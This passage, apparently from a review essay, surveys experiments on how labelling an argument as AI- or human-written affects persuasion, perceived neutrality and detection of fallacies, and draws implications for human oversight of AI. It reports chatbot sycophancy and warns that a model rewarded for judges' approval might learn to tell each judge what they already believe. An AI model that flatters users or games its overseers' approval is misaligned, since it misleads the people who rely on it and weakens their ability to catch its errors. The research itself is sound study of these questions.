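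People can also be averse to an algorithm that has done nothing wrong. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe an experiment with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Software players were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when people knew they were playing against software.

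Doctors sometimes get little benefit from an AI that could have helped them. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, now an old model, had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The researchers suggested several untested explanations, including that the physicians wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions.

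## The same argument labelled as human or AI

Label-swap experiments compare a machine adviser with a human one, which most of the experiments on automation bias did not do. Researchers use the same text or chatbot for everyone, but tell some participants that the source is an AI and others that it is a person. They assign the labels at random and keep the words the same, so a reliable difference between the groups must come from what people believe about the source.

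Comparing real human writing with real AI writing can't isolate the effect of the label, because the writing differs too. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes an experiment by Karinshak and colleagues on messages in favour of vaccination. People who didn't know the source rated AI-written messages above real ones from the CDC, the US public health agency, but people who did know preferred the CDC's. The AI's messages may have been better written but still rated lower because people knew an AI wrote them.

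Letting readers guess the source doesn't solve the problem either. Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, asked people to rate the logic of two texts on the same topic and then say which one an AI had written. About nine in ten guessed correctly. Those who rated the AI's text lower also tended to doubt that AI can reason well, but reading a weak text could have given them that opinion. Some of those who preferred the AI's text praised its evidence, although the AI had invented the studies it cited. They failed to check the citations, but nobody knows whether they would have checked a person's.

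One weakness of label swaps is that the human label is false when an AI wrote the text, and some participants realize this. If researchers then drop those people from the human group, the two groups are no longer comparable. Another weakness is that a human label has to suggest some kind of person, and people respond differently to a professor than to a lobbyist. Some researchers add a third group with no label to find out which label made the difference, but readers in that group still guess at the source.

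### Hearing the other side from an AI

Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, gave more than 2,000 people arguments against their own views. In the first of four experiments, everyone read the same message about universal healthcare, supposedly from either ChatGPT or another participant. The second experiment replaced the other participant with an expert on the topic. Participants then rated how biased, how informative and how intent on persuading them the source was, with higher numbers meaning more of each.

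| Supposed source | Bias | Informativeness | Intent to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (first experiment) | 4.14 | 6.16 | 5.17 |
| Another participant | 4.64 | 5.30 | 5.59 |
| ChatGPT (second experiment) | 4.21 | 6.35 | 5.26 |
| Expert | 5.06 | 5.82 | 6.54 |

ChatGPT's ratings barely changed between the experiments, but people rated the expert as more biased than the other participant and especially as more intent on persuading. So how much more neutral the AI seemed depended a lot on how suspicious people were of the human who disagreed with them. Tormala gives a similar explanation in Walsh (2025), *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, saying that when a person on the other side tries to convince us, we assume that they are uninformed, biased and trying to win.

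The other two experiments tested whether this impression affected how people responded to a message. Participants were more receptive to a message about vaccination, and more willing to share it and look for similar information, when they thought it came from Google's Bard chatbot rather than a social media influencer. They were also more receptive to a message about gun control when it was labelled as coming from PaLM 2, another Google model, rather than an advocacy group. The AI label also made them feel slightly warmer towards people on the other side, with an average rating of 40.5 on a "feeling thermometer", compared with 36.0 under the advocacy group's label.

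This is good evidence for the second link in the chain, that an AI source can activate a belief in machine neutrality. It is much weaker evidence about what that belief does. The AI label also made the source seem more informative, which is a belief about competence. Lu and colleagues ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a label's effect passes through another measured variable, and the results suggested that perceived bias, informativeness and persuasive intent all played a part. But they randomized only the labels, so readers who liked the argument for some other reason may have rated its source more favourably as a result.

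People can be more open to an argument without scrutinizing it less. Tormala told Walsh that the research is "agnostic to whether or not the information is accurate", and none of the four experiments counted how many errors people missed.

### Experiments in which the label changed little

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) asked 1,601 Americans how strongly they supported a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes, then showed them a message in favour of it and asked again. GPT-4o had written every message, and the researchers had corrected its factual errors. Some participants read that the message came from "an expert AI model", some read that it came from "a policy expert", and the rest saw no author.

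The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Those labelled as AI-written raised it by about one point less than those labelled as human-written, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. The AI label could therefore have reduced the messages' effect by almost a third, but it's unlikely to have increased it by even a tenth. Support also didn't differ significantly between messages with the AI label and those with no label, and the AI label didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was.

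Two choices made a difference between the labels' effects harder to find. Both labels described the source as an expert, which may have made the sources seem more similar in competence. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies that few people had strong opinions about, so that the messages had room to persuade. This was sensible, but it meant that participants had little reason to suspect a human author of being on a side they opposed.

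In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), each of the 955 participants described a conspiracy theory or another unsupported belief that they held, then chatted for two rounds with GPT-4o, which argued against it. Some thought they were talking to an AI and others to an "expert". Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100 and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5, with no significant difference between the labels.

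Boissin and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two models predict the same data. It favoured a model that ignored both the label and the chatbot's conversational style by about 518,000 to one. This result is less decisive than it sounds because the simpler model leaves out six terms at once. If each term contributed equally, the evidence against each would be about nine to one, since nine to the sixth power is about 531,000.

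The word "expert" was also ambiguous. In comments at the end, 45 percent of participants in the expert group clearly described a human, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. If many of them thought they were talking to an AI, the two groups would have responded alike whatever people think of machines. Removing those who suspected an AI didn't change the result, but the people who remained may have been more trusting in general.

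In *Artificial Influence?*, Goel and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,690 Americans who each held at least one false or unsupported belief and had them talk to GPT-4o for up to five rounds. Participants thought they were talking to ChatGPT, an expert, or a fellow survey respondent who disagreed with them. Their certainty in the belief fell under every label, and 29 percent switched to the accurate belief. The expert label reduced certainty significantly more than the fellow respondent label did, but the ChatGPT label did not.

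Goel and colleagues thought people might find an AI persuasive because it seemed especially objective or knowledgeable, so they measured both perceptions. Neither affected how persuasive the ChatGPT label was. Goel (2025) points out in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* that an AI whose influence depended on seeming objective would lose that influence if public attitudes changed, unlike one that persuades through the quality of its arguments.

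One well-known result seems to point the other way. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated a social or political question with either another person or GPT-4, then guessed which it had been. Those who thought they had faced an AI had 37 percent higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view. But participants were guessing rather than responding to a label they had been given, so this was not a label swap. Salvi and colleagues suggest two possible explanations, neither of which requires participants to think that the AI was neutral. People may find it easier to concede a debate when there is no human on the other side, or good arguments may have made them suspect an AI.

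### When a human label worked better

Ballot and colleagues expected an AI label to make the model more persuasive, but found the opposite. They recruited 554 people in the US and UK with negative attitudes to the covid vaccine, each of whom described a covid conspiracy theory they believed. Some then had three rounds of conversation with Claude Sonnet 4, which tried to talk them out of it. Some of this group thought they were talking to an AI, and the rest thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. A control group chatted with the model about their experiences with the fire department.

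Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7.1 points out of 100 under the AI label and by about 12.9 under the human label. Participants also rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, by about half a standard deviation, on questions about whether the source's position came from an objective analysis and whether bias influenced its reasoning. In a mediation analysis, perceived neutrality accounted for 3.9 points, or roughly two thirds, of the difference in belief change.

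This supports part of the worry about neutrality, since people seem to have changed their minds more when they thought the source was neutral. In this experiment, however, they saw the human as neutral more often than the AI.

Ballot and colleagues may have inflated the effect by removing 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which left about 180 in the human-label group. About a third of the AI-label group were presumably similarly suspicious people, but they stayed in the analysis. If they didn't change their minds at all, the other two thirds must have lost about 10.4 points of confidence to produce the group's average loss of 7.1, and the label's true effect on comparable people would be about 2.5 points instead of 5.9. The effect would vanish only if the suspicious third had become about five points *more* confident after hearing the case against their theory, so the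 removals probably didn't create the effect.

A bigger problem is that the researchers gave the humans elaborate backstories, such as being journalists practising how to discuss complicated topics. The backstories supplied an innocent reason for the conversation, while participants had to work out for themselves why an AI was arguing with them about covid. Ballot and colleagues acknowledge that the gap could come as much from the humans seeming unusually neutral as from distrust of the AI. A second model had also rewritten the chatbot's replies to sound human, which made them blunter and less polite, and people who expected a courteous AI may have disliked that.

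### Finding fallacies under different labels

All of these experiments measured how people felt about an argument or how much it changed their minds. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers noticed that an argument was bad, so theirs is the closest test of scrutiny. In January 2026 they gave 505 Americans a short introduction to logical fallacies and then 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. In one, the writer argued that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people should just stick to tradition.

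Participants rated the logic of each comment from 1 to 5. They saw one of four labels on every comment, or no label. The comments came from an existing collection that people had written with AI assistance. The researchers avoided politically charged stories, and for each story they showed some participants a sound comment and others a fallacious one.

| Label | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Difference |
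|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |

The last column shows how well readers told good reasoning from bad. They rated fallacious comments 1.28 points lower than sound ones when the comments were labelled as AI, but the gap was only a third as large when they were labelled as human.

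The label affected ratings only when the argument was flawed. Readers rated sound comments almost identically under every label, even though those ratings were well below 5 and could have risen. If the human label had simply made people more generous, it should have raised these ratings too. One would expect this pattern if readers checked comments less carefully when they were labelled as human.

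The timing fits this explanation, but it is limited evidence. Participants with either of the two human-led labels took an average of 25 minutes and 5 seconds, compared with 28 minutes and 17 seconds for everyone else, an average difference of six seconds for each of the 32 comments. Readers who skim are more likely to miss a fallacy, but readers who see nothing wrong with a comment also move on sooner, so quick reading could be a result of missing the fallacies as well as a cause. Nahar and colleagues also pooled the times of the two human-led groups, so the figures don't show how long participants with the plain human label took.

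Readers were not significantly tougher on AI-labelled comments than on unlabelled ones (their fallacy ratings were 2.53 and 2.40), but the human label made them more lenient. Another possibility is that by 2026 many people assume an unlabelled online comment comes from an AI, in which case the group with no label was really a second AI group. Nahar and colleagues don't report what readers in that group assumed. In the policy experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 39 percent of readers who saw no label thought a human had written the message and 31 percent thought an AI had. These assumptions matter for anyone hoping to protect judges by hiding the source.

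Like leniency, trust in the commenter was higher under the human label (rated 3.69) than under the AI label (2.93). Participants missed more under the human label but were no less confident in their judgments, so asking them how sure they were would not have exposed the problem.

The results for the mixed labels suggest that readers cared most about whose ideas they were reading. They took "human with AI assistance" to mean that an AI had polished a person's ideas, and judged those comments as leniently as purely human ones. They stayed critical of comments labelled "AI with human assistance", which they took to mean that a person had refined an AI's ideas. If this carries over to oversight, reviewers could judge a report that an AI drafted and an employee signed off on more or less critically depending on the wording of its byline.

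Nahar and colleagues also gave the comments to three language models, which were much less sensitive to the label. GPT-5.2, for instance, marked fallacies down by 0.65 to 0.80 points under all five conditions. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), however, cites another experiment in which both people and language models placed more trust in identical content when it was labelled as human-written.

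For this task, the result contradicts the third link in the chain, which predicts less scrutiny under an AI label. But the task made checking unusually likely. Half of the comments were fallacious, each was short enough to check without opening any sources, and participants knew that the study was about faulty reasoning. The researchers also didn't ask whether participants thought AI was neutral, so that belief may have been rare in this sample, or common but easily outweighed by the instruction to look for errors.

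### Average effects and believers

As the airline-booking experiment illustrated, a label's average effect depends on how many participants hold favourable beliefs about machines. The average can also hide opposite reactions, if people who believe that machines are neutral judge an argument more leniently when it is labelled as AI while others judge it more critically.

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found a similar pattern in a very different setting. They asked 254 people to rate a very short story by Claude, which was labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human, or shown with no author named. The label had no significant effect on any of four average ratings. But people who were more favourable to AI were more willing to recommend the story, and much more so under the AI label. Each standard deviation in favourability went with a rise in the recommendation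 of 1.17 points out of 7 under the AI label and 0.39 under the human label.

On average, people rated the AI-labelled stories about 0.3 points lower for recommendation, a difference that could be due to chance. Combined with the two slopes, this implies that the AI label lowered ratings by roughly 1.1 points among people one standard deviation less favourable to AI than average. Among people one standard deviation more favourable, it would have raised ratings by about half a point, although Todasco and Cesare report only that the preference for human authors disappeared at that level. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) similarly found that readers who said they knew more about AI reacted less negatively on learning that AI had helped write a text. Neither result is about neutrality, and recommending a story involves no checking, but both show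 that an average can hide differences in how people react to AI authorship.

The average in the fallacy experiment could also be consistent with a sizeable minority of readers believing in machine neutrality and judging carelessly, even though the result looks like a clear refutation. Suppose these believers judged AI-labelled fallacies as leniently as other readers judged human-labelled ones, at 3.35, while everyone else judged them like unlabelled comments, at 2.40. About 14 percent of the AI group would then have to be believers to produce the actual average of 2.53. Allowing for sampling error, the share could be nearly a third, and it could be higher still if the AI label made some of the other readers harsher.

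Ballot and colleagues found some evidence for such a minority. Among participants who thought they were talking to an AI, those with a stronger machine heuristic saw the AI as more neutral (a correlation of 0.51) and changed their beliefs more (0.33). But the researchers measured the heuristic after the conversation, so participants may have rated AI higher because it had just persuaded them, or lower because its argument had annoyed them. The items also asked for direct comparisons, such as whether AI is better than humans at discussing the participant's beliefs, and a participant could agree simply because the conversation had gone well.

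The study didn't measure the heuristic in the human-label group, so it's also unclear whether these people would have changed their minds just as much if the argument had been labelled as human. The airline-booking experiment could rule out a similar possibility because it measured believers' responses to both human and machine agents.

Goel and colleagues ran a more relevant test, in which they asked about objectivity and knowledgeability separately and found that neither belief made the AI label more persuasive. This is the most direct evidence against an effect among believers, but the test could have missed a modest difference, because detecting a difference between subgroups usually takes a much larger sample than detecting an average effect. Experiments can avoid comparing people who already differ by changing the belief itself, for instance by warning people that a chatbot is biased,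 as in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*.

### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say why they disagree.

| Experiment | Supposed human | What the source argued | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Fellow participant, expert, influencer or advocacy group | The opposite of the reader's view | Source seemed less biased; readers more open |
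| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy expert | In favour of little-discussed policies | No significant difference |
| Boissin and colleagues | "Expert" | Against unsupported beliefs | No significant difference |
| Goel and colleagues | Expert or fellow respondent | Against false or unsupported beliefs | No significant gain over a fellow respondent |
| Ballot and colleagues | Student, journalist or trainee social worker | Against covid conspiracy theories | About half the belief change |
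| Nahar and colleagues | Unspecified person | Sound and fallacious points about the news | Readers penalised fallacies more |

Ballot and colleagues suggest that the topic explains why their result differs from that of Boissin and colleagues, who used a similar method. People may be warier of machines when their health is at stake. Other research on health partly supports this. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, reports that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly made up for it. Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*, describes a study in which people found health advice more credible from a nurse than from an AI, although whether the advice matched their intuitions often mattered more. But health can't be the whole explanation, because Lu and colleagues found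 greater openness to an AI on vaccination, and Nahar and colleagues found a large label effect on mostly undramatic subjects such as digital rights and culture.

The timing of the experiments fits their results somewhat better. Google dropped the Bard name in early 2024, so Lu and colleagues probably ran their experiments before then, when fewer people had caught a chatbot making things up. Gallegos and colleagues collected their data in July 2024 and found no difference. Ballot and colleagues used a model that Anthropic released in May 2025, and Nahar and colleagues ran their study in January 2026. People may have become more suspicious of AI over that period, as Ballot and colleagues also propose. But with so few experiments, and with topics and tasks that changed between them, the order could easily be a coincidence. Repeating the original healthcare experiment with the same message and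 labels would help test this explanation.

The kind of human named on the other label probably explains more. Lu and colleagues mostly compared an AI with sources that had an obvious side or something to promote, such as an advocacy group, while Ballot and colleagues used people with no apparent stake. Goel and colleagues used humans between these extremes and found, within a single experiment, that an expert was more persuasive than a fellow respondent who disagreed.

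Even so, the second healthcare experiment shows that people can think an expert more biased than ChatGPT. This is compatible with Goel and colleagues' finding that experts were more persuasive, because readers may suspect an expert of having an agenda and still defer to their knowledge. For oversight, the right comparison depends on who would otherwise make the argument. A company replacing its engineers' safety reports with an AI's should worry that judges might see the engineers as interested parties and the AI as an outsider.

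The experiments also measured different outcomes, and this may be the most important difference between them. An AI label could affect openness, persuasion and fault-finding differently. A reader could be happier to hear an opposing argument from an AI and also quicker to spot its mistakes, in which case Lu and colleagues and Nahar and colleagues would both be right.

Persuasion is particularly hard to interpret because whether it is good depends on who is right. In the three debunking experiments, the AI argued against beliefs with little or no support. Participants in the covid study who resisted arguments labelled as AI kept more confidence in a conspiracy theory, and there is no sign that they had examined the evidence more carefully. In a consultancy experiment, where the AI argues for the wrong answer half the time, the same resistance would reduce errors when the AI is wrong and increase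 them when it is right. Of these experiments, only the one by Nahar and colleagues varied whether the argument was sound, so only its results can be used to distinguish readers who checked an AI's reasoning from those who disliked its source.

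## Changing people's beliefs about a chatbot's neutrality

Goel and colleagues measured how objective people thought ChatGPT was but did not try to change that belief. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tried to change it in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* by warning people, just before they talked to ChatGPT, that it was biased against their political party.

### Warning people that ChatGPT favours the other party

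In December 2025 and January 2026, DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject. Two of these beliefs were that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing and that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed one such belief with ChatGPT for three rounds. The model, GPT-4.1, had instructions to argue for the economists' consensus as persuasively as it could without making up evidence.

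A random quarter of participants saw only a waiting screen before the conversation. Another quarter read a general notice that no AI system is perfectly neutral. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, so Republicans read about progressive websites and Democrats about conservative ones. Half of these people got a stronger version with true facts about Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. Republicans read that he had given money to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. A photograph showed him with a politician from the party they opposed.

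Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, 0.93 points after the milder warning, and 0.86 points after the strong one. The strong warning made ChatGPT 28 percent less persuasive (95 percent confidence interval: 16 to 40 percent). It also reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view, from 34.4 to 22.1 percent.

This is good evidence that an AI influences people more when they don't think it favors the other side. The effect is probably larger among people who believed the warning. For instance, if the warning convinced only half its readers and had no effect on the rest, ChatGPT must have lost 57 percent of its influence over those it convinced. The two warnings had similar effects, so Altman's politics seem to have mattered much less than the claim about training data.

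The warnings seem to have worked mainly through their claim about whose side ChatGPT was on, rather than by making it seem less competent. The general notice, which told people not to treat the AI as a definitive source, had no detectable effect on persuasion. The strong warning did reduce people's trust in chatbots to give reliable information, but only by a tenth of a standard deviation.

A bigger gap in the design is that no participants read a warning that ChatGPT was biased *towards* their own party. If people follow an AI because they think it is neutral, that warning should also make it less persuasive. If they only mind bias against themselves, the warning should have no effect or even make the AI more persuasive. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. The difference matters for oversight because a judge who worries only about hostile bias would be easy to mislead for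 an AI that seemed to be on their side.

### Resistance is not discernment

For anyone hoping to protect judges with warnings, the awkward fact is that ChatGPT was defending the expert view. People who read the strong warning resisted more, and as a result they corrected fewer of their own mistakes. (The model itself decided what the economists' consensus was, and some of the six questions are more contested than others, but it's unlikely that the warned participants were usually right to hold out.)

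People who had read the strong warning wrote longer replies to ChatGPT and argued more, with little sign that they were more dismissive. The transcripts therefore suggest that warned participants were not saving effort by ignoring what ChatGPT wrote. To measure argumentativeness, DiGiuseppe and Robison had another language model compare pairs of conversations and pick the one in which the person was more argumentative, then used the results to score every participant.

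The extra arguing may not reflect better scrutiny, because the scoring instructions counted both demands for justification and flat contradictions as argumentative. Someone who asks ChatGPT which cities saw rents rise under rent control and someone who tells it three times that landlords are greedy would both count as argumentative, though only the first is checking its argument. Scoring requests for evidence separately would show how much of the extra arguing was checking.

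Some discounting of a biased source is reasonable. Suppose an impartial adviser argues for a claim nine times in ten when it is true and one time in ten when it is false. Hearing this adviser argue for the claim should multiply the odds that it is true by nine. Now suppose there is an even chance that the adviser would argue for the claim whatever the facts. The multiplier falls to

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 1.7.

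This applies only when the listener has to take the adviser's word, since evidence the listener can check is worth the same from either adviser. It also applies only if the adviser's bias favours the claim. A Republican who supports rent control and has just read that ChatGPT leans left should find its case against rent control more convincing than before, because one would expect a left-leaning source to defend the policy. Yet DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the warnings reduced persuasion whether or not the participant's mistaken belief matched their party's usual position. Some participants may not have known which party usually takes which side. If they did know, the result looks more like refusing to be persuaded by an opponent than working out which of its arguments to distrust.

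Discernment is the share *t* of an AI's correct arguments that judges accept minus the share *f* of its wrong arguments that they accept, or *t* − *f*. The effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong, as with the emissions figures in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

Suppose judges answering questions with two possible answers accept 70 percent of correct arguments and 50 percent of wrong ones, and a warning cuts both rates by 28 percent, to about 50 and 36. Their discernment, the gap between the two rates, falls from 20 points to 14. In a consultancy experiment where the AI is right half the time, their accuracy falls from 60 percent to 57. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, it falls from 68 percent to 52. The warning would raise accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 58 percent of the time.

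The acceptance rates in this example are invented, and a real warning might well reduce *f* by more than *t*. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment can't show whether their warning did, because ChatGPT always argued for the consensus. A follow-up could have it argue for the mistaken belief half the time, to people who start out on either side, and test whether the warning keeps people from giving up correct beliefs as much as it keeps them from giving up mistaken ones.

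### General notices and disclaimers

The general notice in the same experiment is closer to what companies show their users. Participants who read it ended up only 0.026 points further from the economists' view than those who read nothing. Given the margin of error, the notice could have reduced persuasion by as much as a sixth or increased it by about an eighth, but an effect as large as the strong warning's is very unlikely.

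The notice's wording may be partly to blame. It said that AI systems have limitations, but also that ChatGPT had learned from "diverse datasets", that its designers meant it to be balanced and that companies were working to reduce bias. A reader could easily conclude that ChatGPT was about as neutral as a source can be.

A blunter disclaimer did little better in Germany, where researchers showed 508 adults a conversation in which a chatbot called ChatAI explained the use of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of them first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might be of poor quality. The two halves gave the chatbot similar ratings for trustworthiness and its information similar ratings for credibility. Those who read the disclaimer rated the chatbot as less objective, but only by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the researchers had decided in advance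 to treat an effect that small as negligible.

Many participants may not have absorbed the disclaimer, since 55 percent failed a later question about whether they had received information on the data sources. But excluding those who failed didn't change the results much. Readers may also have had little reason to care, because few people have strong feelings about nanoparticles. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants, by contrast, heard an argument against something they believed, from a source that supposedly favoured their opponents.

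The same researchers then gave 1,059 people information from either ChatAI or a human scientist. They expected participants to see the chatbot as more objective, but participants thought the scientist was. Participants also rated the scientist as more trustworthy (5.64 out of 7, against 5.11) and the scientist's information as more credible (5.38 against 4.96). The data come from February 2024, which weakens the idea that people thought machines more neutral in the early days of chatbots and have since grown suspicious. The result fits better with the idea that a machine's perceived neutrality depends on which human it is compared with. A professor explaining sunscreen has no obvious side, and neither does the student or trainee social worker in Ballot and colleagues' experiment.

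In both German experiments, people who thought the source more objective also thought it much more trustworthy. Participants rated both qualities in the same questionnaire after reading the same text, so a good general impression could have raised both scores, and the correlation doesn't show that perceived objectivity produces trust. Both sources seemed more objective when their answers appeared gradually, as in a live chat, than when the whole text appeared at once.

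### Users who noticed the bias themselves

A judge might notice an AI's slant without being warned. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) report that people who noticed were influenced about as much as people who didn't. The researchers recruited 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to use a version of GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. Hidden instructions made the model liberal for some participants and conservative for others, while a third group used a model with no partisan slant.

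In one task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. They then asked the model about each topic and gave their opinions again. In the other task, they played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. They showed the model their budget, discussed it and submitted a final version.

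The biased models influenced people in both tasks, often against their party's leanings. After talking to the conservative model, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points from their first draft and raised veterans' share by 5.5 points. Republicans who talked to the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0 points. On topics that liberals usually support, however, the liberal model had no more effect than the supposedly neutral one, which itself moved both parties in a liberal direction.

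Afterwards, 54 percent of the people who had used a biased model said it was likely or definitely biased. Their opinions and budgets had not shifted significantly less than those of the people who missed the bias. This seems to contradict DiGiuseppe and Robison's result, but it is much weaker evidence.

Fisher and colleagues had only about 200 people using biased models, and they analysed each party separately. They acknowledge that they could have missed a real difference. By comparison, DiGiuseppe and Robison aimed for 500 people in each group so that they could reliably detect a 25 percent fall in persuasion.

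They also asked about bias only after the conversations. People the model had persuaded might no longer have seen its position as biased, which would make noticing bias look more protective than it is. But a model that argued forcefully might have been both more persuasive and more obviously biased, which would hide any protective effect. Some of the 54 percent may also have been guessing, or may assume that every AI is biased. Estimating how many detected bias would require knowing how often users of the neutral model called it biased too.

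Even so, noticing a model's bias might not help people correct for it. Fisher and colleagues found that the biased models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different considerations. The conservative model wrote about keeping citizens safe and honouring veterans, while the liberal one wrote about a fairer society and support for vulnerable people. A mayor who checked each sentence might find nothing false. To correct for this kind of slant, the mayor would have to think of what the model left out, like the fourth clause in the lease example, and knowing that the model is biased isn't enough to do that.

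Participants also used the model in ways that made them unlikely to notice its bias. In the opinion task, about four in five began by asking it what the topic was, as they might with a search engine. In the budget task, 48 percent asked for the model's opinion, while 20 percent asked for facts.

Fisher and colleagues also tested whether knowledge of AI helped. Participants who said they knew more about AI than most people seemed slightly less affected, but the difference was statistically significant only among Democrats discussing conservative topics. With two kinds of topic and four budget areas in each of two parties, there were at least 12 places to look for an effect. If knowledge made no difference at all, the chance of at least one significant result in 12 independent tests would be

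1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46.

The researchers treat the finding as a hypothesis for later work, which seems right. People's ratings of their own knowledge are also a poor guide to what they know, and they don't show whether practice at finding an AI's errors would help.

### Does an AI seem neutral because it agrees?

People might think a source is neutral because they like its conclusion, so perceived neutrality could be a result of agreement as well as a cause of persuasion. This is a practical worry with chatbots because they tend towards sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that is likely to agree whether a user asks if movies are getting longer or if they are getting shorter.

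Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people talk with GPT-4o about a real conflict from their own lives, such as not inviting a sibling to a party. The model had instructions to treat the person's actions as justified for half of the participants and as unjustified for the rest. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the flattering version felt more in the right than the other group, by about one point out of seven. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, and they trusted the model more.

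Some participants described the flattering AI as "objective" or "fair", and one credited it with "helpful guidance free from bias". But participants used such words just as often about the critical version, so in this experiment perceived neutrality did not depend on whether the AI agreed with them. Stanford University (2026) interprets the result as a sign that people couldn't tell when an AI was being too agreeable. People also missed the bias of the critical version, which was following instructions too and would have found fault with almost anyone.

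Political conversations produced a different result. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although the researchers had told both how to respond. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which participants discussed gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their views, questioned their views or had no special instructions. A control group chatted about cats and dogs. The later experiments added newer models and topics such as abortion and immigration.

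The two sets of results may differ because the researchers measured neutrality differently. Cheng and colleagues counted how often people mentioned objectivity in their own words, which could miss a difference that a direct question about bias would reveal. The subject probably matters too. Someone asking about a quarrel with a sibling may want an outside opinion and take criticism as a sign of honesty, whereas in an argument about gun control, disagreement suggests that the other party is on the opposing side.

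However, in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with about 80 people, participants trusted a balanced chatbot (5.49) at least as much as one that reinforced their views (5.17). They trusted one that opposed their views least (4.56). These ratings measure trust, not neutrality, but they suggest that people can trust a visibly balanced AI as much as one that flatters them.

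Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published their study in *Science* with an additional experiment, in which 801 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. The flattering reply had a larger effect on whether people felt in the right and would make amends when they thought the adviser was more objective. The researchers conclude that perceived objectivity amplifies the effect of flattery. However, the same pattern would appear if people called a reply objective because it had convinced them. People convinced by either reply would then rate the adviser as more objective, so the difference between the effects of the two replies would be largest among those who gave high ratings.

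DiGiuseppe and Robison avoided this problem by randomly assigning the warnings before anyone had heard ChatGPT's arguments. Their results, together with those of Rathje and colleagues, suggest that people are more persuaded by an AI when they think it is impartial, and also think it is more impartial when it agrees with them. If researchers ask judges how neutral an AI was after the judges have reached a verdict, the ratings will therefore partly reflect whether the judges liked its answer.

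The second direction of influence could also distort training. If developers reward a model for winning judges' approval, it may learn to argue for whatever each judge already believes. Those judges would then tend to see the model as unbiased, and a warning that it favours their opponents would seem obviously false to them.

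## Checking answers from a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues tested whether people can tell when an AI is wrong, and did so more directly than DiGiuseppe and Robison. They gave people answers from a language model that was right three times out of four, but told them only that it was right most of the time.

The model chose which answer to defend, an arrangement that researchers call open consultancy. A judge who always agrees is then right as often as the model. In ordinary consultancy that judge would score only 50 percent, because the model is told to defend a wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a kind of consultancy. Everyday use is closer to the open version, since ordinary chatbots aren't told to be wrong half the time.

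### Four hard questions

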